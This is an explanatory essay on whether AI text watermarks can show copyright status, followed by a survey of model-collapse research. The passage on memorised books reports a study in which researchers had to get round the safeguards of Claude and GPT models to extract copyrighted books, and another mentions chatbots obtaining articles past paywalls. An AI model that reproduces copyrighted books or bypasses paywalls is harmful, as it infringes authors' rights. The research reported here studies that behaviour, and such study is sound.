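Under American law, copyright in the essay depends on which expression came from a person. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, the Office's report confirms that an author who uses AI as an aid keeps the copyright. Even if Claude rephrased every sentence, the essay might still follow the student's sequence of arguments and examples, and copyright can cover a detailed structure as well as exact words. Someone who copied the essay because it carried the mark would probably infringe. Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* describes writers who use Claude to edit their own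 work and object to it carrying a mark. Their complaint would be much more serious if readers took the mark as permission to copy.

A novelist spends six months on a book with Claude. She plans the plot and characters, has Claude draft each chapter several times, keeps the best version of each scene, rearranges the chapters and writes the ending herself. Tens of thousands of Claude's words remain in the book, so the evidence of a watermark is even stronger than for the ghost story.

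The novelist still owns much of it. She wrote the ending, and her selection and ordering of the scenes can qualify for copyright in the same way as Keirsey's arrangement of picture fragments. An older case also supports her. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled on a book whose publisher attributed its contents to celestial beings. The court held that copyright could not protect the work of divine beings, but it upheld the book's copyright because people had asked the questions and had selected and arranged the answers. A novelist who questions a language model for six months has a comparable claim.

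Her rights have gaps, though. Another writer could probably reuse a paragraph of description exactly as Claude wrote it. But nobody else can tell which paragraphs those are, because Claude also drafted passages that she rewrote. Someone who wants to copy a page needs to know how she worked, and a detector that looks for watermarked passages could only roughly indicate which wording Claude chose.

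The last text is the ghost story again, with the same mark from Claude, but this time copied in Britain. If section 9(3) works as its drafters intended, either the user or Anthropic made the necessary arrangements and has 50 years of copyright. If the section fails because of the originality test, the story is free of copyright in Britain, as it is in the United States. A careful British publisher would have to assume that the story has an owner. In court, the mark would count against the publisher, because section 9(3) applies only to works with no human author, and a strong mark makes it easier to believe that the story has none.

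### The mark as evidence

Anthropic doesn't offer its watermark as proof of authorship. It writes that the mark doesn't establish ownership or change users' rights under the company's terms. On its help page, it calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" even about where a text came from. The title of United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes a similar point.

A supporter of the copyright proposal could reply that courts rarely have conclusive evidence, and that police are right to investigate a fingerprint on a window even though it doesn't prove a burglary. Similarly, a watermark could be useful evidence if it made one answer about who owns a text more likely, even without settling the question.

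A watermark can make it more likely that a text is free of copyright, but it does not establish that it is. In a hypothetical set of 100 self-published novels, people wrote 50 without a model and 30 in close collaboration with Claude, while Claude generated the other 20 from a single prompt each. Only those last 20 have no owner under American law, so the chance that a given book has none is 20 per cent. A perfect detector would flag the 50 books made with Claude, and the chance for a flagged book would be 40 per cent. A copier who relied on the mark would therefore be wrong 60 per cent of the time. A better detector would not help, because the collaborations carry the mark too. The chance would be higher for a type of text that people seldom rework, such as product descriptions, but most of the evidence would then come from knowing the type of text rather than from the mark.

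During registration, a watermark could prompt the Copyright Office to question an applicant, as news coverage did in Allen's case. Suppose an applicant claims to have written every word of a novel, but a detector finds a strong watermark throughout. The examiner could ask the applicant to explain this and identify the AI-generated parts. This would be a good use of watermarks because the examiner only needs to know whether a model supplied more than a trivial amount of the wording, and a watermark throughout a long text is strong evidence that it did. The applicant can also respond before the Office makes a decision.

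The number of applications limits even this use. If the Office ran a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent on half a million human-written texts, it would send 5,000 people letters about AI they never used. The real number would be smaller because many applications are for pictures or music, and checking only suspicious applications would avoid most of the mistaken letters. The Office would also need access to each company's detector, and finding no watermark would be weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because so much AI text is unmarked.

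In litigation, a watermark would mostly help the person accused of copying. In the United States, a registration certificate obtained within five years of publication creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are true. The accused copier has to produce evidence against that presumption, and a signed detection result for a long text could be that evidence, at least where the certificate doesn't mention AI. The claimant would then have to produce drafts, prompts and chat records, and the court would decide on those. Keirsey's time-lapse video and the missing records in Beijing influenced the outcomes in this way, and a watermark can't replace that kind of evidence.

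The defendant could also attack the registration itself. Under American law, a registration fails if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. A watermark may help show that the information was false, but it doesn't show that the applicant knew this, and in 2022 the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses the applicant. An applicant who sincerely believed that six months of prompting made her the author of every sentence might therefore keep her registration.

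Even if a challenge to the registration succeeded, the text would not become free of copyright. The author would lose the certificate, which the owner of an American work generally needs before suing, but she would keep the copyright in her own contributions and could apply again with the proper exclusions.

A watermark might also reduce the damages owed by someone who copied a marked text in good faith. American law holds copiers liable regardless of intent, so relying on a detector's result is no defence. But intent affects the award when the owner claims damages fixed by statute. A court can then award up to 150,000 dollars per work for deliberate infringement and as little as 200 dollars if the copier had no reason to think the copying was unlawful. A detection result obtained before copying would help to show good faith, though less so once people commonly know that authors use Claude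 to edit their own writing. It would usually not help if the published copy carried an ordinary copyright notice with the author's name, because the statute then bars the copier from claiming innocence to reduce damages.

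## Other people's rights in marked output

The one-prompt ghost story was free of copyright in the United States as long as Claude had not copied it from someone else. A text without an author of its own can still contain another person's work, and that person keeps their rights in that work whichever tool produced the text.

### A translated novel

Suppose a Spanish author published a novel in 2015, and a reader asks Claude to translate it into English chapter by chapter. Claude chooses every English word, and the translation runs to about 130,000 tokens. If one token in three offered an even choice between two words, a Gumbel watermark would score about 60 standard deviations above chance, leaving no practical doubt that the text was marked.

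The author still controls the translation. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with about 180 member countries, gives authors the exclusive right to translate their work, or to let others do it, for as long as copyright in the original lasts. American law treats a translation as a derivative work, a new work based on an older one, and making one requires permission from the older work's copyright owner. Anyone who publishes the English version without permission infringes, and so does anyone who copies it from the publisher's website.

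When a person translates a novel into English with permission, the author owns the copyright in the story and the translator owns the copyright in the English wording. If Claude translates it instead, the wording has no copyright of its own under American law, because no person chose the words, but the author still owns the copyright in the story. A watermark is therefore good evidence about the copyright status of the wording, but it doesn't show whether the story is protected.

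Now suppose the reader pastes in *Don Quixote*, which is long out of copyright. Claude's English version would be free to copy in the United States. The two translations would carry equally strong marks, though a living author controls one and nobody owns the other. That legal difference comes from the Spanish originals, and the detector checks only the English text. If a publisher bought the English rights to the living author's book and translated it with Claude, its edition would also carry the same mark as the pirated one.

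### Passages a model has memorised

When a user asks for a translation, the user supplies the protected text. A model can also supply protected text itself, because training stores some passages almost word for word in its parameters. Researchers call this memorisation and usually measure it by checking how much of a known text a model can reproduce. Short matches can be coincidences, so the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the computer scientist Cooper explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026).

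*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of a few famous ones, including the first *Harry Potter* book.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked whether commercial chatbots would also reproduce books, despite their safeguards against such copying. In August and September 2025 they tested four models on eleven copyrighted books, counting only long passages that matched the original nearly word for word. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

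| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to get round its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94 per cent of each of four books, two in copyright and two out of copyright. Most of the researchers' other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. They mostly chose books that Llama had memorised heavily, so the results describe very famous books better than ordinary ones. They also used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the companies. All four models are well over a year old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

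*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported a higher figure, that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a copyrighted book after further training on other books. Cooper argues that the method can't support this. It counted any run of five consecutive words that matched the book, and pooled the matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. A phrase like "two cups on the table" will turn up in that much fiction whether or not the model has memorised anything. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding that the models sometimes reproduced hundreds of consecutive words. Cooper published the criticism because people preparing lawsuits had asked about citing the 85 to 90 per cent figure.

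Text that a model has memorised carries hardly any watermark. When a model recites a page of *Harry Potter*, nearly every next word is certain, so a detector would probably find no watermark on the page, and nobody would take it as free of copyright.

The danger comes from recited passages inside longer texts. Suppose a model writes a story of 1,000 tokens, 200 of which it recites from a published novel. If one in three of the remaining tokens is a choice between two equally likely options, a Gumbel mark still scores about four standard deviations above chance over the whole story. The detector flags the story, and a reader who takes that to mean it is free of copyright copies it, including about 150 words from the novel. Neither the reader nor the person who typed the prompt is likely to recognise the recited passage.

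### Characters and summaries

Copyright can also cover a distinctive character, apart from any one picture or story. Someone who asks an image model for a plumber from a video game may get Nintendo's Mario without having named him. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. In a similar case in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China held a company liable because its service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 dollars. A watermark would mark all of these pictures as entirely AI-made, even though they show copyrighted characters.

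Summaries are harder to judge because copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas. A chatbot can report that a minister resigned on Tuesday even if it learned this from a newspaper. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed authors to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's detailed plot summary of *A Game of Thrones*. The judge held that a jury could find the summary similar enough to the novel to infringe, but did not decide whether it did.

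In a case before the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google because Gemini had used its articles to answer users' questions. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to the court, describes publishers' complaints that chatbots take their articles without permission or payment and that readers who get a summary may not visit the site.

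Szpunar proposed that a chatbot's answer can infringe if it reuses an article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only reports the facts would not infringe on that ground. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he also considers it relevant whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting past a paywall. The chatbot's operator would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business, or if the operator had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

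The opinion, delivered on 3 November 2026, doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had urged the court to be cautious because the facts are unclear and the ruling could have consequences far beyond this case. If the judges follow Szpunar, anyone deciding whether a marked summary is free to copy in the EU would have to compare it with the article it summarizes.

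### The rulings on output

In November 2025 a Munich court decided one of the first European cases on what a chatbot may reproduce. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had found that ChatGPT would give users the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos", sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. Meese reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) that the court held OpenAI had infringed copyright both by keeping the lyrics in the model and by giving them to users, and ordered it to stop and pay damages.

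The court also held OpenAI liable for the output, because simple requests, such as asking for a song's chorus, had been enough to produce the lyrics. It added that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked the infringing output. OpenAI has appealed, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an online summary, lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno. Users could obtain recordings that GEMA describes in *Court rules in favour of music creators* as indistinguishable from songs such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The court also applied American law to Suno's copying in the United States and rejected its defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*,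 American judges had accepted that defence in two cases about training on books, largely because the models did not reproduce the books for users. Suno's model did reproduce the songs. Suno says it is considering an appeal.

In November 2025 the High Court in London took a different view of what a model contains. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. The court ruled that the model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich court in the Suno case compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also keeps an imperfect version of the original. Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright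 questions*. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim that the generated pictures infringed its copyright, so the British courts have yet to rule on that.

The small part of the case that Getty won involved watermarks. Some pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion included distorted copies of the visible marks that Getty and its iStock brand print across their preview photographs, because the model had learned the marks along with the photographs. The court found that a few of these pictures infringed Getty's trade marks. Mills points out in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (2026) that Stability AI can't pass that liability on to its users.

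All of these claimants sued AI companies, and none of the cases involved someone who had relied on a mark when copying output from a stranger's website. Such a person could still be sued, because copyright owners can act against anyone who copies or publishes their work. Meese notes that GEMA already wants licence fees when users make AI-generated versions of its members' songs available to the public.

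### What "marked means free" would reward

If people or the law treated every marked text as free to use, someone who wanted to publish a protected thriller could ask Claude to reword it sentence by sentence. The new version would still infringe, because it would keep the plot, the characters and the order of events. It would also carry a genuine watermark, because Claude chose the words. Forging a watermark takes skill, but anyone with an ordinary account could do this for a few dollars' worth of tokens.

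Pictures can be marked with even less AI editing, because a pixel-level watermark can cover a whole photograph even if someone only used an AI tool to brighten the sky.

This would make the mark less reliable even if the detector never made a mistake. Of the 100 hypothetical self-published novels, 50 were marked, and 20 of those came from a single prompt each and had no owner. If copiers ran the 50 unmarked novels through Claude and posted the results, there would be 100 marked books, and only 20 per cent would be free of copyright. The sellers of the 20 single-prompt books would want to remove the mark, and could do so by having an unmarked model reword their books. Then none of the marked books would be free of copyright.

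A legal system is unlikely to adopt a rule that all watermarked output is free of copyright, since a stranger could then end an author's copyright by pasting a book into a chatbot and having it repeat the text.

A weaker version would treat marked text as free of copyright until someone shows that they own it. Authors would then have to search the web for marked versions of their books in every language. They often couldn't tell whether a version was marked, because AI companies limit their text detectors to verified organisations. Meanwhile, the copier could keep selling the book until the author noticed.

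### Rights outside copyright

A text or picture that is free of copyright everywhere may still infringe other rights. A generated picture of a trainer with Nike's logo can infringe Nike's trade mark if a rival puts it on a shoebox, whoever owns the picture. Many countries and American states also let people control the commercial use of their face or voice. In 2024, Tennessee extended its law to cover imitations of a singer's voice. An advertiser who wants to use a marked recording that sounds like a famous singer needs to check the rights in the voice as well as the song.

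AI companies also limit the use of output by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use output to develop competing models, even where nobody holds copyright in it. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer that collects marked pages from the open web has probably not agreed to anything by doing so, though it may have accepted the same terms when it opened an account for its own staff. The developer could learn from a mark whose terms to check, but not who generated the text or what that person had agreed to.

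### What a usable label needs

If a watermark can't show that a text is free to use, something else must. Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes standard copyright licences, already offers two labels for this purpose.

The first, CC0, is for people who want to give up their own rights. A photographer who applies CC0 to a picture waives all copyright in it worldwide, as far as the law permits. German law doesn't let authors abandon copyright entirely, so CC0 also includes a fallback licence that lets anyone use the work for any purpose. CC0 doesn't affect trade marks or guarantee that nobody else has rights in the work.

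The second, the Public Domain Mark, is for works that are already free of copyright, such as a scan of a seventeenth-century map. A museum might attach the mark to tell visitors that it knows of no copyright in the work anywhere in the world. The mark has no legal effect, and Creative Commons advises against using it for works that are still protected in some countries.

| Label | Who makes the statement | What it covers | If it is wrong |
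|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Someone giving up their own rights | That person's rights, worldwide | The real owner can sue the copier, and CC0 gives the copier no warranty |
| Public Domain Mark | Anyone, such as a museum | A work believed free everywhere | The copier bears the risk |
| Content Credentials | Whoever signs the file's note | The file's origin and history | The signature identifies the signer but promises no compensation |
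| Watermark | Nobody | Some of the wording or pixels | Nobody has made a promise |

CC0 already suits the one-prompt ghost story fairly well. The user may own nothing in the United States and perhaps 50 years of copyright in Britain, and CC0 lets them give up whatever rights they have without working out which those are. A British court might treat the AI company as the author, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms pass any rights the company has in the output to the user, so the waiver should cover that case too. CC0 doesn't work for the translated novel, because the reader who pasted it into Claude can't waive the Spanish author's rights.

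A careful publisher would therefore need a label to include more than a waiver. For the ghost story, a named person would state that they generated it with Claude, gave the model no one else's text, and waive their own rights. They would say which countries the statement covers, and that it applies to the story's 3,000 words but not to the cover photograph. They would also say what happens if the statement is false, for example that they will pay the publisher's costs.

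Even an honest user can't promise everything, because they know whether they pasted in a novel but not whether Claude recited a paragraph from one. The company is better placed to answer for memorised passages. The Munich court similarly held the provider responsible for what simple prompts produce and the user responsible for what the user provokes. Microsoft and several other AI companies already promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over output, on conditions such as leaving the built-in filters on. Those promises don't cover a stranger who copies the customer's text from a website, and extending them to everyone would be expensive. Labels backed by a real remedy are therefore more likely to come from businesses that charge for them, as stock photo agencies do, than from millions of individual users.

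Content Credentials could carry such a statement, but the format doesn't supply the promise, so the signer would still have to make one.

### Tying copyright to disclosure

Several proposals would use the law to make this information available. European scholars proposed a duty to mark unprotected output, which would let readers look up whether a work has no owner. The duty depends on users admitting that they contributed nothing creative, and so giving up the chance to sell the work as their own.

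Under the American proposal, AI companies would own the copyright in marked output. This would give them a reason to keep their marks working, and anyone who wanted to use a text would know whom to ask for permission. Supporters also think courts would find this easier than weighing each user's contribution. The companies might not want the copyright, though, if it made them responsible for everything their users produce.

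Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who helped found Creative Commons, suggested in 2023 that work made with AI should receive copyright only if the AI system registers it, with a record of who made it and when. A marked text missing from the register could then be treated as not owned by the person who generated it. This comes closest to the aim of the copyright proposal, because a search of the register would show whether that person could claim copyright, which the mark can't show.

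Lessig's rule would conflict with the Berne Convention, which forbids member countries from making copyright for foreign authors depend on formalities such as registration. The conflict doesn't arise for the ghost story, which has no human author. But a French novelist who spent six months arranging and rewriting Claude's drafts is an author, and the United States couldn't deny her copyright because her software hadn't registered the work. The register also wouldn't list the Spanish novel a translation was based on unless the system recorded what users pasted in.

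### What a watermark could add to a label

If a picture is separated from its label, a watermark in the picture could help a reader find the label again. If the watermark held a number, software could use it to look up the original label in a public register. A 48-bit watermark, like Stable Signature's, has room for about 281 trillion different numbers. The text watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI carry no number, so text would need another way to carry its label.

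A text watermark could still test one part of a label. Someone might declare that Claude wrote all of a 10,000-token story, while the detector finds the mark everywhere except in one stretch of 400 tokens. If one token in three is an even choice between two options, a Gumbel mark would normally raise the score of that stretch by about 67, against chance variation of about 20, so a checker could tell that the mark was missing. A person might have written the passage, or Claude might have recited it from a published book, and the checker could compare those 300 words with known texts. The test would miss shorter passages, because at 50 tokens, the length researchers accept as evidence of memorisation, the expected rise is about 8 and the chance variation about 7.

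This test would not flag the translated novel, because its mark has no gaps. The signer would have to state on the label whether they gave the model anyone else's text. American law already penalizes some false statements of this kind. Someone who knowingly attaches false copyright information to a work in order to enable or hide infringement can owe the copyright owner between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. The penalty doesn't apply to an honest mistake, and the owner has to find the signer first.

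## What happens to models trained on the output of models

Removing machine-written text from training data is worthwhile only if that text harms the models trained on it. Researchers first warned in 2023 and 2024 that it would ruin them. Later work found that the damage was worst in set-ups where each model's output replaced the human data, which no developer does. AI companies now train on machine-written text on purpose. A narrower harm is still likely: models may lose what is rare in their data, such as little-known facts, unusual styles and languages with few speakers.

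### How a rare fact gets lost

A model learns from a finite sample, which misses things. Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions a certain village. An ideal model would copy the collection's proportions exactly, so each document it writes would have a one-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the village. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the thousandth power) that none of them does. The village would then be lost to a model trained only on those documents, and to all later models in the chain. If each new model is trained only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one, the probability that the village has vanished is about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. A town that half of the documents mention would turn up about 500 times, give or take 16, so it is in no such danger.

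This loss doesn't show up in averages. If the first collection mentions 100 villages once each, the tenth generation will still contain about 100 mentions of villages, but they will cover only about 16 villages, with an average of about six mentions each.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "statistical approximation error" for the error that comes from training on a limited sample. It proves that even if this were the only error, a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before, would end with every document the same. Real models also make other errors, for example because a model is too simple for its data. If a model can only draw a curve with one peak, and the data are the heights of a group of toddlers and adults, it will predict many people of a height that nobody in the group has.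 The next model then learns these invented heights as if someone had measured them. Training may also settle on a poor fit even when a better one exists.

### The simplest case, in numbers

Suppose each generation has to estimate one number, such as an average height, from n measurements that scatter around the true value with variance σ². The first model uses real measurements. The variance of its error, meaning the average squared distance from the truth, is σ²/n. It then produces n artificial measurements that scatter around its own estimate, and the second model averages those. The second estimate contains the first model's error plus a fresh one of the same size. If each generation's data replace the last, the error variance after t generations is

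tσ²/n

If the data accumulate, the measurements from generation i make up only one i-th of the pool when they arrive. Their fresh error moves the pooled average one i-th as far, and because variance measures squared distance, it adds only 1/i² as much:

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. With n = 1,000, σ = 1 and t = 50, the error variance is 0.05 if the data are replaced and 0.0016 if they accumulate, even though only 2 per cent of the accumulated pool is real by then.

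Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the result for accumulated data in linear regression, where a model predicts a quantity from several others, and compared it with an earlier proof for replaced data. They also describe a middle case, in which each model trains on as many points as the accumulated pool would hold, but all of them come from the previous model. In that case the error grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The table adds two comparisons that use only real data.

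| What generation t trains on | Error variance, t = 10 | Error variance, t = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points from the previous model | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 × t points, all from the previous model | 0.0029 | 0.0045 |
| All points so far, real and synthetic | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| The original 1,000 real points only | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 × t real points | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

Accumulating data keeps the error small, but the 49,000 synthetic points never make the estimate better than the original 1,000 real points would alone, because they came from models whose only information about the true height was that first sample. Another 49,000 real measurements would have cut the error by a factor of 50.

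### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known test in *Nature*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block to produce an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that set and continued this way for nine generations. They repeated the whole chain five times.

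The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity was 115 before any training on the articles and 34 after training on the real ones. In the later generations it was 20 to 28 points higher than that. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original articles into each generation's training, the decline was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

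Much of the models' text had become repetitive, so the researchers tried penalising repeated phrases. That made things worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original. They had also generated all the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Beam search loses rare wording faster than random sampling would, so it probably caused part of the decline.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared three loops in which image models trained on earlier models' pictures. One loop used only those pictures, one added a fixed set of real photographs, and one added new photographs in every generation. The researchers also varied how strongly the generator favoured polished pictures over varied ones. Without enough fresh photographs, either quality or variety fell within a few generations. "MAD" stands for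 Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

### Keeping the human data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the original data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers either replaced the old collection with the new one or added the new one to it before training the next model. The table shows the results for their smallest model, which has 9 million parameters. The last column converts the loss, a standard measure of prediction error, into perplexity.

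| Training data | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 1.82 | 6.2 |
| Generation 4, new stories replace old | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| Generation 4, replaced, but with four times as many new stories | 2.18 | 8.8 |
| Generation 4, new stories added to old | 1.74 | 5.7 |
| Generation 10, new stories replace old | 2.91 | 18.4 |

Larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, showed the same pattern. The slight improvement in the accumulating case doesn't prove that the synthetic stories taught the model anything, because that model trained on four times as much text as the first model and so had more training steps.

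The results depended heavily on how the models sampled text. The main experiments sampled tokens at the model's own probabilities. In another run, the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes likely tokens even more likely. With replacement, the loss then reached 9.85 after ten generations, close to the loss from random guessing. With accumulation, it was only 1.75 at generation 4.

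In chains of models that generate faces, error rose much more slowly when new pictures were added to the training data than when they replaced it, but it did rise. The later models continued to draw men and women with varied faces, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear from the pictures, even though the models could still reproduce a hat or a pair of glasses when given a photograph that contained one.

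Accumulation also requires each model to train on all the data so far, which takes more compute each time. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added a case with a fixed compute budget, where the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. Across five kinds of model, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and in most cases it levelled off.

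They also tested when synthetic data help by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers to users' requests. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse, and a model trained only on real examples did better than one trained on a mixture with ten times as many real examples. Removing all the synthetic examples sometimes improved the model more than doubling the number of real ones did.

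### What a small synthetic share costs

The most alarming claim about small amounts comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data and found that the error on real cases is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of data points, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how much the synthetic data's pattern differs from the real one. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so eventually more data of the same mixture no longer help. The paper's abstract gives 1 per cent as a synthetic share that can have this effect, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with a figure of 0.1 per cent.

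The formula implies a smaller problem than these percentages suggest. When c² = 1, which the researchers class as very low quality, the floor is 0.01 at a synthetic share of 10 per cent and 0.0001 at 1 per cent. With σ = 1, the first term falls to 0.0001 only when there are 10,000 data points for every quantity the model has to learn. So 1 per cent of bad data does eventually stop progress, but at an error so low that many models would never reach it. Better synthetic data have a lower c², which lowers the floor in proportion.

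Dohmatob and colleagues checked the prediction on GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, which they trained on children's stories mixed with imitations written by an earlier model. Even a moderate share of imitations slowed the improvement that more data normally brings. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't run far enough to show this. When they trained models only on synthetic stories, larger models did worse than smaller ones once the data set was big enough, so scale alone shouldn't be expected to solve the problem.

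This result is consistent with the one on accumulation because the two papers asked different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps rising, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling. In the height example it does neither, and levels off at about 0.0016 however large the pool grows.

### What counts as collapse

Much of the dispute since then has been over what "model collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper. They show that the *Nature* paper defines early collapse as the loss of rare cases, but that its main theorem concerns a different failure, in which an average drifts away from the truth. Two groups also interpreted the same graph in opposite ways. Alemohammad's group had trained a face generator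 on real photographs plus a growing number of synthetic ones, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. Alemohammad's group saw this as the decline they had warned of, while Gerstgrasser's group saw it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

The height example gives the same split verdict. The third row of the table, in which all data accumulate, counts as collapse or not depending on the definition:

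| Definition of collapse | Does the accumulating case collapse after 50 generations? |
|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | No, it levels off at about 0.0016 |
| The error is higher than with the real data alone | Yes, 0.0016 against 0.0010 |
| The error is far higher than with the same amount of natural data | Yes, 0.0016 against 0.00002 |
| More data no longer reduce the error | Yes |
| Rare cases disappear | An average can't show this |

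The third definition is close to the one in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). It is the hardest to pass because it compares a model with one that would have needed 49,000 more real measurements. That comparison is fair only if those measurements exist. For new writing on the web, people would have to have written the extra text.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that the set-ups behind the alarming results don't resemble real training. Developers don't discard existing web data after training a model. Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, while developers got better at filtering out poor text. The large companies already have copies of the web from before ChatGPT. The researchers also calculated how long it would take for every document to become the same in the simplest model of collapse,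 the one in which villages disappear. The number of generations is proportional to the size of the data set, so with about a quadrillion tokens of public text it would take trillions of successive models. A developer who found a new model worse than the last could go back to the older data.

Their calculation is about total collapse, but rare facts can vanish much sooner. A village's chance of vanishing depends on how many documents mention it, not on the size of the collection. In the chain that replaces its data, a village with one mention has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first generation, whether the collection has 1,000 documents or a billion. A village with 20 mentions would have about a 97 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare data, though they forecast no catastrophic rise in average error, and they say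 that nobody knows how much will be lost or how fast.

The worried side has a second good argument, based on *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper from Alemohammad's group. The paper distinguishes mitigating the decline, where the error settles at a level worse than the first model's, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. It reports that no known method had achieved prevention without information from outside the loop, such as new real data or someone to check the output. Stored copies of the old web supply such information about the world up to 2022. But information about a law passed in 2025 or a slang word that teenagers began using last summer can only come from newer pages, where human and machine writing are mixed.

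### Newer theory: how much fresh data is enough

Most of the early work either kept the original data or threw it away. In reality people go on writing, so each generation also gets some new human text. The height example can include this. If a share α of every generation's 1,000 points is new and real, and the rest comes from the previous model, each generation inherits only a fraction 1 − α of the previous error, and the variance settles at

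(σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − α)²)

The error settles at 0.0013 with 50 per cent fresh real data, at 0.0053 with 10 per cent, and at about 0.05 with 1 per cent. So even 1 per cent stops the error from growing for ever, but 0.05 is the error that the chain without real data reaches after 50 generations.

This may be why recent papers seem to disagree. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that even 1 per cent of real data changes the nature of the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed proportions aren't enough and that more human data is required than earlier work implied. The first concerns whether the error stays finite, and the second whether it stays acceptable. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same set-up to image generators over 20 generations, with 10, 50 or 90 per cent fresh data. It derives a minimum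 for the error one generation adds and traces how that error carries over to the next.

The early experiments also had each model learn only from its own predecessors, whereas the web contains the output of many companies' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied several models that each start with some private data, publish text, and then train on a mixture of their original data and everyone's output. They found that a model can gain knowledge it lacked from text that another model publishes, because that text reflects the other model's private data. But the models also grow more alike on the tasks they all share.
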